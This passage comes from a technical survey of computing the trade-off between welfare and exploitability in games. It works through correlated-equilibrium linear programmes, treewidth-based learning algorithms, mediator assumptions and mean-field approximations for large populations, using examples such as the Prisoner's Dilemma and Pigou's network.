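| **Same problem, sum-of-squares algorithms** | Quasi-polynomial cost (Kothari and Mehta) | None, but covers only these algorithms |
| **Two players, whole frontier with a fixed error** | Quasi-polynomial algorithm (Lipton, Markakis and Mehta) | None |
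| **Two players, tolerance above about 0.31** | Polynomial algorithm with a constant fraction of optimal welfare (Czumaj and colleagues) | None |
| **Coordinated play, full payoff table** | Polynomial algorithm | None |
| **Coordinated play, compact description** | Best coarse correlated equilibrium is NP-hard to find (Papadimitriou and Roughgarden; Barman and Ligett; Liu and colleagues) | P ≠ NP, to rule out a polynomial algorithm |
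| **Coordinated play, low treewidth** | Lower bound on running time from 2026 | Strong form of ETH, now refuted; no replacement yet |

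## Computing the frontier when play can be coordinated

Many of these difficulties disappear if the planner can coordinate the players and the payoff table is small. Maximising welfare subject to a limit on exploitability is then a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. Exploitability here is the coarse kind, meaning the most any player could gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing the planner's recommendation.

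### The linear programme

The unknowns are the probabilities π(a), one for each combination of actions a. The planner's problem is to

maximise Σ π(a) × [u_1(a) + … + u_n(a)]

subject to

Σ π(a) × [u_i(b_i, a_−i) − u_i(a)] ≤ ε for every player i and action b_i,

where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The payoffs are known numbers, so the objective and the constraints are linear in the probabilities. Independent play would break this, because each π(a) would have to be a product of the players' separate probabilities.

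The programme is easily adapted to maximise the worst-off player's expected payoff. The planner adds an unknown t, requires every player's expected payoff to be at least t, and maximises t. The budget can also be negative, so that anybody who departs must lose at least its absolute value. In the café example, a planner who tosses a coin and sends both friends by the direct route can meet any budget down to −0.5.

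### The frontier in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Let x be the probability that both players cooperate and y the probability that exactly one does. Both defect the rest of the time, so welfare is 0.4 + 0.8x + 0.6y. Let each player be equally likely to be the lone cooperator, since favouring one player wouldn't raise welfare and would give the player who cooperates more often a larger gain from defecting.

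A player who commits to defecting gains 0.4 whenever both would have cooperated, and 0.2 whenever only that player would have. The expected gain is 0.4x + 0.1y. Committing to cooperation never helps, so the programme reduces to

maximise 0.4 + 0.8x + 0.6y

subject to 0.4x + 0.1y ≤ ε and x + y ≤ 1.

Raising y adds 6 to welfare for each unit of exploitability, while raising x adds only 2, so the planner should raise y first. Welfare rises from 0.4 with a slope of 6 until the budget reaches 0.1, where y is 1 and welfare is 1.0. Under this plan, a coin toss decides who defects. To use a larger budget, the planner has to replace coin tosses with mutual cooperation, which adds 0.2 to welfare and 0.3 to exploitability per unit of probability. The slope falls to 2/3, and welfare reaches its maximum of 1.2 at a budget of 0.4.

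| Exploitability budget | Best welfare, independent play | Best welfare, coordinated play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.05 | 0.631 | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.786 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 1.067 |
| 0.3 | 1.117 | 1.133 |
| 0.4 | 1.200 | 1.200 |

Coordination helps most at a budget of 0.1, where it adds about 0.21. It adds nothing at either end, because mutual defection and mutual cooperation need no coordination.

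### Why the frontier is made of straight lines

The coordinated frontier never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every plan that a smaller one allows. It is also concave (its slope never increases) because the planner can randomise between any two plans.

To see why it consists of straight segments, put a price on exploitability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, welfare minus 6 times the expected gain from defecting is

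0.4 + 0.8x + 0.6y − 6 × (0.4x + 0.1y) = 0.4 − 1.6x,

which is never more than 0.4. So no plan within the budget has a welfare above 0.4 + 6ε. A price of 2/3 gives another upper limit, 14/15 + 2ε/3, and a price of zero gives 1.2. The frontier is the lowest of these three lines at each budget. Liu and colleagues prove that the same holds in every finite game, using linear programming duality. Each constraint has its own price, only finitely many lists of prices matter, and each list gives a straight line.

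Software normally returns these shadow prices along with the plan. They give an upper bound on welfare that proves the plan is optimal, and such bounds are hard to get under independent play. Their sum is the slope of the frontier (at a corner, one of the two slopes), so it also shows how much welfare a slightly larger budget would add.

That slope can be zero or any positive number. It is zero in the Stag Hunt, where the best outcome is already an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues get a very large slope by changing the Prisoner's Dilemma so that a lone cooperator gets slightly less than 0.2 instead of nothing. If the lone cooperator gets 0.19, the outcome where one player cooperates and the other defects has a welfare of 1.19 and an exploitability of 0.01. Mutual defection still has a welfare of 0.4, so the slope at zero is at least 79.

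Concavity rules out the sudden drop in welfare that occurs under independent play when a lone defector gets 0.61 and the budget tightens from 0.01 to 0.009. A coordinating planner can meet the tighter budget by using mutual cooperation 90% of the time and mutual defection otherwise. This gives a welfare of 1.12, compared with about 0.42 under independent play.

Liu and colleagues also show that, in any game with payoffs from 0 to 1, the best plan with a budget of ε achieves at least a fraction ε of the highest possible welfare. This bound is weak for small budgets. At a budget of 0.1, the guaranteed share is only 10% of the optimum, whereas the coin toss in the Prisoner's Dilemma achieves 83%.

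### Reaching the points between corners

When the frontier is made of straight segments, optimizing a weighted sum of welfare and exploitability gives a corner for almost every choice of weights. If exploitability is penalized r times as heavily as welfare is rewarded, the best plan in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection when r is above 6, the coin toss when r is between 2/3 and 6, and mutual cooperation when r is below 2/3.

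Liu and colleagues use the minimax form instead:

minimise max{w × E(π), (1 − w) × (W* − W(π)) ÷ n},

where w is between 0 and 1. With w = 5/6 and two players, the two terms are equal when 10E = 1.2 − W. On the frontier's first segment W is 0.4 + 6E, so E is 0.05 and W is 0.7. The plan is mutual defection half the time and the coin toss otherwise. Equal weights give the coin toss itself.

They prove that for any positive budget, some w reaches the best plan, and that every w below 1 gives a plan with the highest welfare possible at its level of exploitability. When the payoff table is small, this method has little advantage over putting the budget directly into the linear programme. In larger games, the minimax form is useful because it leads to an algorithm that doesn't need the whole table.

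### A game between a correlator and a deviator

The linear programme has one unknown for each cell of the payoff table, so it too grows exponentially with the number of players. With 30 players and two actions each, it has over a billion unknowns but only 61 constraints, apart from the requirement that probabilities can't be negative. By a standard result in linear programming, some optimal plan uses no more combinations of actions than there are constraints, so at most 61 here. That plan is short enough to write down, but finding it is in general NP-hard.

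Liu and colleagues build a plan one combination of actions at a time. They treat the minimax problem as a zero-sum game between two imaginary players. The correlator chooses a combination of actions for everyone. The deviator chooses either one player and an alternative action, or a new combination for all the players. The deviator's payoff is the average gain of whoever departs, multiplied by w for a single player and by 1 − w for the whole group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the unweighted gains are as follows, leaving out departures that never help.

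| Correlator's choice | Row player defects | Column player defects | Both switch to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Only row cooperates** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Only column cooperates** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Both defect** | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

With equal weights, a correlator who tosses a coin to choose between the two middle rows limits the deviator's gain to 0.1 in every column. A deviator who picks the columns with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 gains at least 0.1 against every row. These bounds match, so the coin toss is optimal.

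In larger games, the two sides learn by a method called follow the perturbed leader. In each round, each side adds up how well every option would have done against the opponent's past choices, adds random noise to the totals, and picks the option with the highest total. The noise keeps the two sides from constantly reversing their choices in reaction to each other. After T rounds, the planner's policy is to pick one of the correlator's T combinations at random.

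This works because each side's average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Regret is the amount by which the best fixed option would have beaten the side's actual choices. When both sides of a zero-sum game have little average regret, their average play is close to optimal. Many other learning methods have the same property, but they would have to store a probability for each of the billion combinations, while follow the perturbed leader stores only one combination per round.

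### Treewidth and the search for the best combination

The correlator still has to find the best of a billion combinations in every round. This is feasible if each player's payoff depends on only a few other players.

Suppose 30 shops stand in a row, each chooses a high or low price, and each shop's profit depends on its own price and those of the shops next door. Liu and colleagues link two players if both affect the same player's payoff, so here each shop has links to the shops up to two doors away. A tree decomposition arranges the players in overlapping groups, called bags, and connects the bags in a tree. It has to meet three conditions:

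1. Every player is in at least one bag.
2. Every linked pair is together in at least one bag.
3. If a player is in two bags, the player is also in every bag on the path between them.

The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a network is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. A tree has treewidth 1, and a network in which all n players are linked to each other has treewidth n − 1. For the shops, the bags can be {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, ..., {28, 29, 30}, which gives a treewidth of 2.

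Dynamic programming then finds the best combination by working from one end of the row to the other. For each pair of prices that shops 28 and 29 might charge, the algorithm records the best price for shop 30 and the resulting score. It carries these scores into the bag {27, 28, 29}, records the best price for shop 29 given those of 27 and 28, and continues in the same way to the first bag. There it picks the best prices for shops 1, 2 and 3, then looks up the other shops' prices in its records. Each of the 28 bags has eight combinations of prices, so the algorithm examines 224 cases instead of a billion. The deviator uses the same method to find its best departure.

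The total running time is of the order of

T × (number of groups that might depart) × (number of bags) × A^(treewidth + 1),

where A is the largest number of actions any player has. For the shops there are 31 possible groups, the 30 individual shops and all of them together, so each round takes roughly 7,000 steps, up to a constant factor.

In this example, Liu and colleagues' formula guarantees an error of at most 0.01 in the minimax score only after about two billion rounds. But the planner can check the actual error at any point. The most that any deviator could gain against the computed plan is an upper bound on the optimal score, and the least that any plan could concede to the deviator's average play is a lower bound. Dynamic programming computes both bounds, and the planner can stop when they are close.

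Liu and colleagues use binary search to find the w that meets a given exploitability budget. For a budget of 0.05 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first two values, w = 0.5 and w = 0.75, give exploitabilities of 0.1 and 0.067, which are too high. The next value, 0.875, gives 0.04, which is within the budget, and later steps close in on 5/6. Each step requires running the learning algorithm again, and the algorithm's errors matter more as w approaches 1. If the minimax score is off by δ, total welfare can fall short by up to nδ ÷ (1 − w). With two players, w = 5/6 and δ = 0.01, the shortfall can be as large as 0.12.

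Liu and colleagues proved a lower bound that rules out replacing A, the base of the exponential dependence on treewidth, with anything smaller, but they assumed the strong form of ETH, which is false. Their proof starts from the problem of colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Each point becomes a player who picks a colour and always gets 0, and each link becomes a player who has no choice and gets 1 if the colours at its two ends differ. No player can gain by changing their choice alone, so at any budget of zero or more, the highest welfare equals the number of links exactly when a valid colouring exists. Computing the frontier is therefore at least as hard as colouring.

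A lower bound for colouring with three or more colours still holds under a weaker assumption, CNF-SETH, as Greilhuber, Marx and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth*. CNF-SETH concerns logical formulas with conditions of unlimited length, and the new 3SAT algorithms don't refute it. Liu and colleagues' conclusion therefore appears to follow from CNF-SETH instead for games with at least three actions per player.

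### Crowds of identical players

Low treewidth is realistic for shops in a row but not for drivers on a shared road. With 1,000 drivers, each affects all the others, so the treewidth is 999 and the algorithm is no faster than using the full table.

If the drivers are interchangeable, however, the planner can shrink the linear programme more simply, by deciding only how many drivers take each road and assigning the places at random. Shuffling the drivers' places in any plan leaves total welfare unchanged and can't increase the largest gain. With 1,000 drivers and two roads, the programme then has only 1,001 unknowns, one for each possible number of drivers on the first road.

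Liu and colleagues' version of Pigou's network is small enough to solve this way by hand. Three drivers choose between a slow road, which always gives a driver a payoff of 0.25, and a fast road, which gives 1 to a single driver, 0.5 each to two drivers and nothing to three. The best Nash equilibrium has two drivers on the fast road, with a welfare of 1.25. One driver on the fast road gives the highest welfare, 1.5, but either of the others could gain 0.25 by switching to it.

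Suppose the planner assigns the places at random. A driver who commits to the fast road in advance gains 1/6 on average if the planner assigns one driver to that road, but loses 1/12 on average if the planner assigns two, because committing sometimes makes the road too crowded. These effects cancel if the planner uses the first arrangement a third of the time and the second the rest of the time. Welfare is then about 1.33 with zero exploitability, so coordination beats the best Nash equilibrium without allowing any exploitability. As the exploitability budget increases from zero, the frontier rises with a slope of 1, reaching 1.5 at a budget of 1/6.

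### Experiments

Liu and colleagues tested their algorithm mainly on the problem of minimising the gains of departing groups. They compared it with Hedge, online mirror descent, follow the regularised leader, and follow the perturbed leader, four standard learning methods that each player runs separately. When players learn this way, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium without a planner, but not necessarily a good one.

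Each method ran for 10,000 rounds in the small games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the four methods converged to mutual defection, with a welfare of 0.4, while the new algorithm reached the coin toss, with a welfare of 1. The difference in welfare is partly due to different aims, since the four methods are designed to reach zero exploitability and the coin toss has an exploitability of 0.1.

The Stag Hunt is a fairer test because it has a good equilibrium to find. In this version, two stag hunters get 1 each, two hare hunters get 0.5 each, and if they split up, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. The three methods that start with equal probabilities settle on hare, as expected, because hare yields 0.65 on average against an opponent who picks at random, while stag yields 0.55. The new algorithm compares whole combinations of actions, so it can directly find the better equilibrium,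 where both hunt stag.

They also generated random games by drawing every payoff uniformly between 0 and 1, and allowed every possible group of players to deviate. The equilibrium least vulnerable to group deviations was nearly as good as the best plan of any kind, but none of the four learning methods came close to it. The problem in these games therefore comes much more from which equilibrium the players reach than from requiring an equilibrium.

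The largest tests used polymatrix games, in which a player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from separate interactions with each neighbour. The researchers linked pairs of players at random, with an average of one neighbour each in the basic setting. They ran three series of tests, varying the number of players in the first, actions in the second and neighbours in the third. The second and third series used 30 players. All methods ran for 100,000 rounds, and the tests allowed departures only by one or two players. The standard methods' play became more vulnerable to departures by pairs as these games grew.

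In these games, the payoff of a player with 20 neighbours depends on the choices of 21 players, which would link all of them and raise the treewidth to at least 20. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues add an artificial player for each side of each interaction. The artificial player makes no choices and collects that side's payoff from the interaction. If the original network is a tree, the treewidth then stays at 2 however many neighbours a player has.

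The exploitability-welfare frontier was plotted for only four small games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Pigou's network and Chicken. The results for larger games show that the algorithm can run on them, but not how accurately it would trace their frontiers.

### Games with several stages

When players act repeatedly, even a two-player game can have a very large payoff table. A full strategy specifies an action for every situation a player might face, so 20 situations with two actions each give about a million strategies. The planner also has to decide when to reveal the recommendations.

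One option is to give each player a complete policy at the start, which leads to the normal-form correlated equilibrium. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) distinguishes finding any such equilibrium from deciding whether one exceeds a given level of welfare, which is usually what a planner needs to know.

Another option is the extensive-form correlated equilibrium. As *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) describes it, a mediator draws complete strategies for all players at the start but privately recommends each action only when a player reaches that decision. Players then know less about what the others will do, which makes it harder for them to tailor a deviation.

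Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, report that finding the welfare-maximising equilibrium is NP-hard for the common notions of correlated equilibrium. They give polynomial-time algorithms for two other notions, one of which needs an extra assumption. Their method adds the mediator to the game as another decision-maker. Here, the extensive-form correlated equilibrium corresponds to a mediator who forgets information, and they attribute the hardness to this forgetting. The problem may therefore be easier for a planner whose system can remember what players have told it.

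*Value-Set Iteration* (2025) addresses the computation of optimal correlated equilibria in games with no fixed end. A planner might prefer a stationary policy in these games, one whose recommendations depend only on the current state, but such policies can be hard to compute. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete. This holds even with two players, two actions each, and only one player able to influence the state, whereas the linear programme for a one-round game of that size has only four unknowns.

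### Who tosses the coin?

The coordinated frontier assumes that someone can coordinate the players. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) describes this mediator as a trusted third party that can specify everyone's policy before deployment and then withdraw. Such a mediator is plausible for software agents that load their instructions in advance, or for advertisers who all use the same bidding service, but less plausible for rivals with no common adviser.

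The players also have to trust the mediator to randomize honestly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a dishonest mediator could always choose the row player to cooperate. Welfare would still be 1, but the row player would get nothing and could gain 0.2 by defecting. A single recommendation wouldn't reveal the cheating. A coin toss that both players can watch would solve this, and it would do no harm if they had already committed to the result.

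Commitment is the more demanding assumption. If players can decide after hearing their recommendation, the planner can limit the gain from ignoring each one. For every recommended action a_i and alternative b_i, the constraint becomes

Σ π(a_i, a_−i) × [u_i(b_i, a_−i) − u_i(a_i, a_−i)] ≤ ε × (probability of recommending a_i),

where the sum runs over the other players' actions. This is still a linear programme for any given budget, but its frontier can look very different. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who hears "cooperate" can always gain at least 0.2 by defecting, however rarely the planner gives that advice. With a budget below 0.2, the planner can therefore never recommend cooperation, and the best welfare is 0.4. At 0.2 it jumps to 1, since the coin toss becomes acceptable. At 0.3 it is about 1.07, compared with 1.13 when players commit in advance. The frontier is no longer concave,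 because a player who has already heard the advice doesn't average its temptation with that of other recommendations.

How much the planner loses depends on the game. In Pigou's network, the plan with a welfare of 1.33 works without advance commitment, as long as the planner keeps the drivers' assignments private. A driver sent to the slow road then doesn't know which of two equally likely ways the other drivers are split between the roads. Switching would gain 0.25 in one case and lose 0.25 in the other, so on average the driver gains nothing by switching.

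## Replacing a large population with one representative agent

Counting the drivers on each road keeps the linear programme small because there are only two roads. N players with A actions each have A^N joint actions, so 1,000 advertisers with ten possible bids each have 10^1000. Counting how many advertisers make each bid, without recording who they are, still leaves about 3 × 10^21 cases, and advertisers usually bid many times as their budgets run down. A planner for a large population therefore needs an approximation whose size doesn't depend on N.

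Mean-field games replace a large population with one representative agent. Huang, Malhamé and Caines introduced them in 2006, and Lasry and Lions did so independently in 2007, using an idea from statistical physics. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model assumes an infinite population of identical agents. No single agent can affect the population as a whole, so it is enough to study one agent who responds to the distribution of all the others.

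### From a policy to a distribution

Time runs in steps from 0 to H − 1. At each step an agent is in a state s, such as the money left in an advertising budget, and takes an action a, such as a bid. The population distribution μ_t gives the share of agents in each state at time t. An agent receives a reward r(s, a, μ_t) and moves to state s' with probability P(s' | s, a, μ_t), so the other agents matter only through μ_t. (When drivers care how many others choose a road, the distribution has to cover actions as well as states.)

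In this model, π denotes a policy, not a joint plan as before. At time t, an agent in state s who follows π chooses action a with probability π_t(a | s). If everybody follows π, the distribution at the next step is

μ_{t+1}(s') = Σ μ_t(s) × π_t(a | s) × P(s' | s, a, μ_t),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. Starting from a known μ_0 and applying this formula repeatedly gives the whole sequence of distributions, written μ^π.

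For example, suppose advertisers either have money or have spent it all. Each hour, those with money bid with probability one half. Each bidder wins with probability 1 − m/2, where m is the share of advertisers who still have money, and a winner spends everything. If everyone starts with money, half of the bidders win in the first hour, so a quarter of all advertisers run out and m falls to 0.75. With less competition, a bidder wins with probability 0.625 in the second hour, and m falls to about 0.52. We can predict m exactly even though each advertiser's outcome is random, because chance averages out in an infinite population.

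### Best responses and exploitability

Let V(π', μ) be the expected total reward of an agent who follows π' while the distribution follows μ. The exploitability of π is

E(π) = max over π' of V(π', μ^π) − V(π, μ^π).

Both terms use μ^π, because one agent's departure doesn't move the distribution. Finding the best departure is therefore a problem for a single agent, which a computer can solve backwards from the last step:

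v_t(s) = max over a of [r(s, a, μ_t) + Σ P(s' | s, a, μ_t) × v_{t+1}(s')],

where v_t(s) is the most an agent in state s can still earn from time t onwards, and v_H is zero. With 100 states, ten actions and 24 steps, this takes about 2.4 million operations, whether the policy is for a thousand advertisers or a billion.

A policy π and a sequence of distributions μ form a mean-field equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

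1. Best response: no other policy earns an agent more than π when the distribution follows μ.
2. Consistency: μ is the sequence that results when everybody follows π.

Exploitability is zero exactly when π and μ^π meet both conditions. It averages over starting states and the policy's random choices, so it can be small even if some agents could gain a lot by deviating.

Pigou's two-road example shows how large this difference can be. The slow road takes an hour, and the fast road takes p hours if a share p of drivers use it. If every driver takes the fast road with probability p, the average journey lasts 1 − p + p² hours. A driver who always takes the fast road needs p hours, so exploitability is (1 − p)².

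| Probability of taking the fast road | Average journey (minutes) | Exploitability (minutes) | Gain for a driver sent to the slow road (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | – |
| 0.9 | 54.6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 50.4 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 47.4 | 5.4 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 15 | 30 |

Accepting an exploitability of 36 seconds shortens the average journey by more than five minutes, but the 10% of drivers sent to the slow road could each save six minutes by ignoring the advice.

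### The social optimum

Welfare in this model is the average reward when everybody follows the policy:

W(π) = V(π, μ^π).

Maximising social welfare in this setting is called mean-field control. This resembles finding a best response, except that the distribution changes with the policy. A driver choosing between Pigou's roads considers only their own travel time, which is p on the fast road when a fraction p of drivers use it. The planner also counts the delay that each extra driver causes the others on that road, which adds another p. The planner therefore stops adding drivers when 2p reaches 1, the fixed travel time on the other road, so the drivers split evenly.

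The price of anarchy in this network is 4/3, but it can be much higher in other games. In a mean-field Prisoner's Dilemma that Laurière and colleagues describe, if a share c of the population cooperates, cooperators get 4c − 1 and defectors get 4c. Welfare is 3c and exploitability is c. The only equilibrium has no cooperation and a welfare of zero, while the optimum has a welfare of 3, so the price of anarchy is infinite.

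Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, study when the equilibrium and the optimum coincide. In their main examples, each agent controls its own movement and incurs a cost that depends on its position and everyone else's. An optimal equilibrium exists from every starting distribution if and only if moving a few agents from one place to another never changes the average cost to the rest. Cardaliaguet and Rainer note that this condition seldom holds in practice.

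When it fails, the loss depends on the size of that external effect. Let q be the square of the effect, summed over places and times along the equilibrium path. The loss is at least of order q² and, under extra convexity assumptions, at most of order √q. The lower bound leaves out short periods at the start and end. For small effects, the range is wide. If q is 0.01, the bounds are 0.0001 and 0.1, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the game. The result is therefore more useful for detecting a welfare loss than for estimating its size.

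*Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (Carmona, Graves and Tan, 2018) derives an exact formula for the price of anarchy in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In these games, the equilibrium and the social optimum handle individual fluctuations in the same way and differ only in how they steer the population's average state. If that average starts at zero, the equilibrium loses no welfare. The price of anarchy also approaches 1 as the penalty on actions becomes very large.

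### How many agents are enough?

In a finite population, the actual distribution differs from the predicted one. If N drivers each take the fast road with probability p, a driver on that road expects a journey of p + (1 − p)/N hours, because their own car always adds to the traffic. The average journey is p(1 − p)/N hours longer than the model predicts, and exploitability is (1 − p)²/N hours lower. With 1,000 drivers, the error is at most 0.9 seconds for the average journey and 3.6 seconds for exploitability.

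The errors are this small because travel time is proportional to the number of drivers, so random fluctuations cancel out on average, which they don't do in general. With 1,000 agents, the share in a given state typically differs from its predicted value by up to 1.6 percentage points, and this difference shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents.

*When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) assumes that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz, which means that a change in the population distribution changes them by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change. It proves that if N agents all follow a mean-field equilibrium policy, the policy's exploitability is at most of order 1/√N.

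The constant in this bound can be very large. An error in the distribution at one step carries over to the next, multiplied by at most some factor L, so the bound after t steps is proportional to 1 + L + … + L^t. This sum grows exponentially with t if L is above 1. Yardim and colleagues give formulas for the constants in their appendix. Suppose a game has ten states, ten steps and L = 1, and its rewards run from 0 to 1 and change at most one for one with the distribution. The formula then guarantees that the predicted total reward is within 0.1 of the true value only if there are about 100 million agents. In many games the error will be far smaller than this worst-case bound, so simulating the N-agent game is usually more informative.

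In some games, the mean-field approximation is accurate only for a huge population. In one that Yardim and colleagues construct, agents repeatedly move left or right, and the side with more agents attracts still more. An infinite population that starts evenly split stays that way. In a finite population, chance makes one side slightly larger, the imbalance multiplies, and everyone soon ends up on the same side. The exploitability of the mean-field equilibrium policy then grows in proportion to the horizon H, unless the number of agents N is at least of order 2^H. Ignoring constants, that means about a million agents for 20 steps and a trillion for 40. The approximation can therefore be unreliable when popular choices attract more agents. This problem can't arise if agents' movements don't depend on the population.

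Slow convergence can also occur in games with no fixed end, where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's. When γ is 0.9, the worst-case error can shrink as slowly as N^(−0.15). Halving the error at that rate would take about 100 times as many agents, instead of the usual four times.

Djete and Touzi prove two versions of their bounds for individual agents. The first covers every agent if the game meets a stronger smoothness condition. The second needs only the usual condition, but it excludes agents whose starting states fall outside a range that widens as the population grows.

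### Mean-field games can still be hard

Removing the number of agents, N, from the problem doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding an approximate equilibrium can be PPAD-complete even in games with only two time steps where agents' movements don't depend on the population.

One proof embeds an ordinary two-player game in a population. Half the agents start as row players and half as column players. In the first step, each agent picks an action and moves to a state that records it. In the second, each agent receives that action's expected payoff against the other half of the population. Solving the mean-field game therefore solves the two-player game. Because the average reward is half the two players' combined payoff, the construction also extends Gilboa and Zemel's result to show that finding the mean-field equilibrium with the highest welfare is NP-hard.

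The PPAD results concern tolerances that shrink as the game gets larger, so they don't rule out a fast algorithm for a fixed tolerance. Efficient methods also exist for some classes of games, such as those in which agents prefer to avoid crowds and their movements don't depend on the population.

In models where the population settles into a steady state, even finding the steady distribution for a fixed policy can be PPAD-complete, and the planner needs that distribution to compute the policy's exploitability. With a finite horizon, one pass through the recursion is enough to find the population distribution.

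The distribution can also be too large to work with, since it may need a number for every pair of state and action. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, address this by learning a shorter summary of it from past data. Their test game has 25 combinations of origin and destination with 16 routes each, which makes 400 pairs, but travel times depend only on the traffic on 56 road segments. With neural networks of equal size, their method predicted rewards better than methods that didn't fully exploit this structure, and it produced policies closer to equilibrium. However, past data cover only the distributions that earlier policies produced, and a new policy may lead to a very different one.

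### Carrying the guarantee over to N agents

Let W_N(π) be the average reward, and E_N(π) the exploitability, when N agents all follow π. Suppose that for every policy π,

|W_N(π) − W(π)| ≤ δ1 and |E_N(π) − E(π)| ≤ δ2.

If π is (ε1, ε2)-Pareto-efficient in the mean-field model, it is (ε1 + 2δ1, ε2 + 2δ2)-Pareto-efficient in the N-player game, compared with other policies that all agents share.

To prove this, suppose some shared policy ρ broke the guarantee. Then

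W_N(ρ) ≥ W_N(π) + ε1 + 2δ1 and E_N(ρ) ≤ E_N(π) − ε2 − 2δ2,

with at least one strict inequality. Moving from W_N to W changes each policy's welfare by at most δ1, so

W(ρ) ≥ W_N(ρ) − δ1 ≥ W_N(π) + ε1 + δ1 ≥ W(π) + ε1.

Similarly, E(ρ) ≤ E(π) − ε2. One of these inequalities is still strict, so π would not be (ε1, ε2)-Pareto-efficient in the mean-field model, which is a contradiction. Each error counts twice because the model may make π look better than it is and ρ look worse.

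The proof needs error bounds for every policy, not only equilibrium policies, because ρ could be any policy. Intermediate results in the appendix by Yardim and colleagues provide these bounds, since they cover any shared policy and any departure from it. For 1,000 drivers on Pigou's roads, a policy that is exactly efficient in the mean-field game is efficient to within 1.8 seconds of average journey time and 7.2 seconds of exploitability.

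However, adding 2δ2 to the tolerance brings back the blind spot for policies with low exploitability and poor welfare. A weighted sum again gives a stronger guarantee. If the score λ1 × W(π) − λ2 × E(π) is within ε of the highest possible in the mean-field model, the corresponding score with N agents is within ε + 2(λ1δ1 + λ2δ2) of the highest for any shared policy. No shared policy that is at least as stable can then have more than

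ε ÷ λ1 + 2δ1 + 2δ2 × λ2 ÷ λ1

of extra welfare. With λ2 four times λ1, the best mean-field policy in Pigou's network sends drivers to the fast road with probability 0.9. For 1,000 drivers, the guarantee is that no equally stable shared policy shortens the average journey by more than about 31 seconds. A planner with a firm exploitability budget should also tighten it by δ2 before solving the mean-field problem.

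Comparing only shared policies loses nothing within the mean-field model, because whenever different groups follow different policies, a single randomised policy produces the same distribution, average reward and average gain from departing. In a finite population, assigning roles can help by removing random fluctuations. For example, sending exactly half of an even number of drivers to each road gives a slightly shorter average journey than having each driver toss a coin. The planner could also randomise over recommendations for the whole population, as in the coordinated plans for small games. Laurière and colleagues report that mean-field versions of correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium carry over to N players with an error of order 1/√N.

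### When the assumptions fail

A mean-field model assumes anonymity, meaning that agents care how many others do something but not which ones. This is reasonable for drivers on a motorway, but not for shops that compete mainly with the shop next door. Laurière and colleagues describe several extensions for agents that differ from one another. The simplest divides the population into groups, each with its own rewards and distribution. The accuracy of the approximation then depends on the size of each group. In a group of 25, the share of agents in a state can easily be ten percentage points away from its predicted value. Graphon games go further by letting the strength of interaction vary between pairs of agents.

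An advertiser who places a fifth of all bids violates the assumption that each agent's influence is negligible. If that advertiser deviates, the distribution changes noticeably, but the formula for exploitability holds it fixed, so the computed gain from deviating could be too high or too low. One solution is to model the large advertiser as a separate player who faces a population of small ones.

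Smooth dependence on the distribution often fails when there are thresholds. Suppose a bridge closes whenever more than half of all drivers try to use it, and the planner tells each driver to use it with probability one half. In the mean-field model, exactly half of the drivers use it and the bridge stays open. In a finite population, it closes about half the time, however many drivers there are. With 1,000 drivers, lowering the probability to 0.45 would make the bridge close less than once in a thousand times. Auctions can have similar jumps, because a tiny change in a competing bid can decide who wins.

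The model also assumes that everyone follows the same policy. If some agents ignore the advice, the distribution shifts, and having more agents doesn't reduce this error. How much it matters depends on how the others respond. Suppose the planner recommends an even split on Pigou's roads, but a tenth of drivers always take the fast road. The average journey takes only nine seconds longer, and the fast road becomes less attractive to everyone else. In games where a choice becomes more attractive as more agents make it, the same number of departures could trigger many more.

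Shocks such as a snowstorm or a public holiday affect all agents at once, so the distribution of agents across states remains random even in an infinite population. A policy based only on an agent's own state can't adapt to these shocks. Laurière and colleagues recommend policies that also depend on the current distribution. These policies are harder to compute and require the planner to observe the distribution.

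## Solving the large-population problem by smooth optimisation

In a mean-field model, computing the welfare and exploitability of a given policy takes little computation. Finding a policy that balances them well is harder, because exploitability has kinks that disrupt gradient methods and local minima that can trap them. Guo and colleagues call the planner's two-objective problem MESOB ("Mean-field Equilibria and Social Optimality Balancing") and their method MESOB-OMO, where OMO stands for occupation measure optimisation. The method handles the kinks by adding variables and smooth penalty terms so that ordinary gradient methods apply. The local minima remain, and they limit what the method's theorems guarantee in practice.

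### Kinks and dips

Suppose everyone in a large population picks one of two messaging apps, and each person's reward is the share of people on the same app. If a share p picks the first app, the average reward is p² + (1 − p)², and the reward on the better app is max{p, 1 − p}. Exploitability is the reward on the better app minus the average reward.

| Share on the first app | Welfare | Exploitability |
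|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
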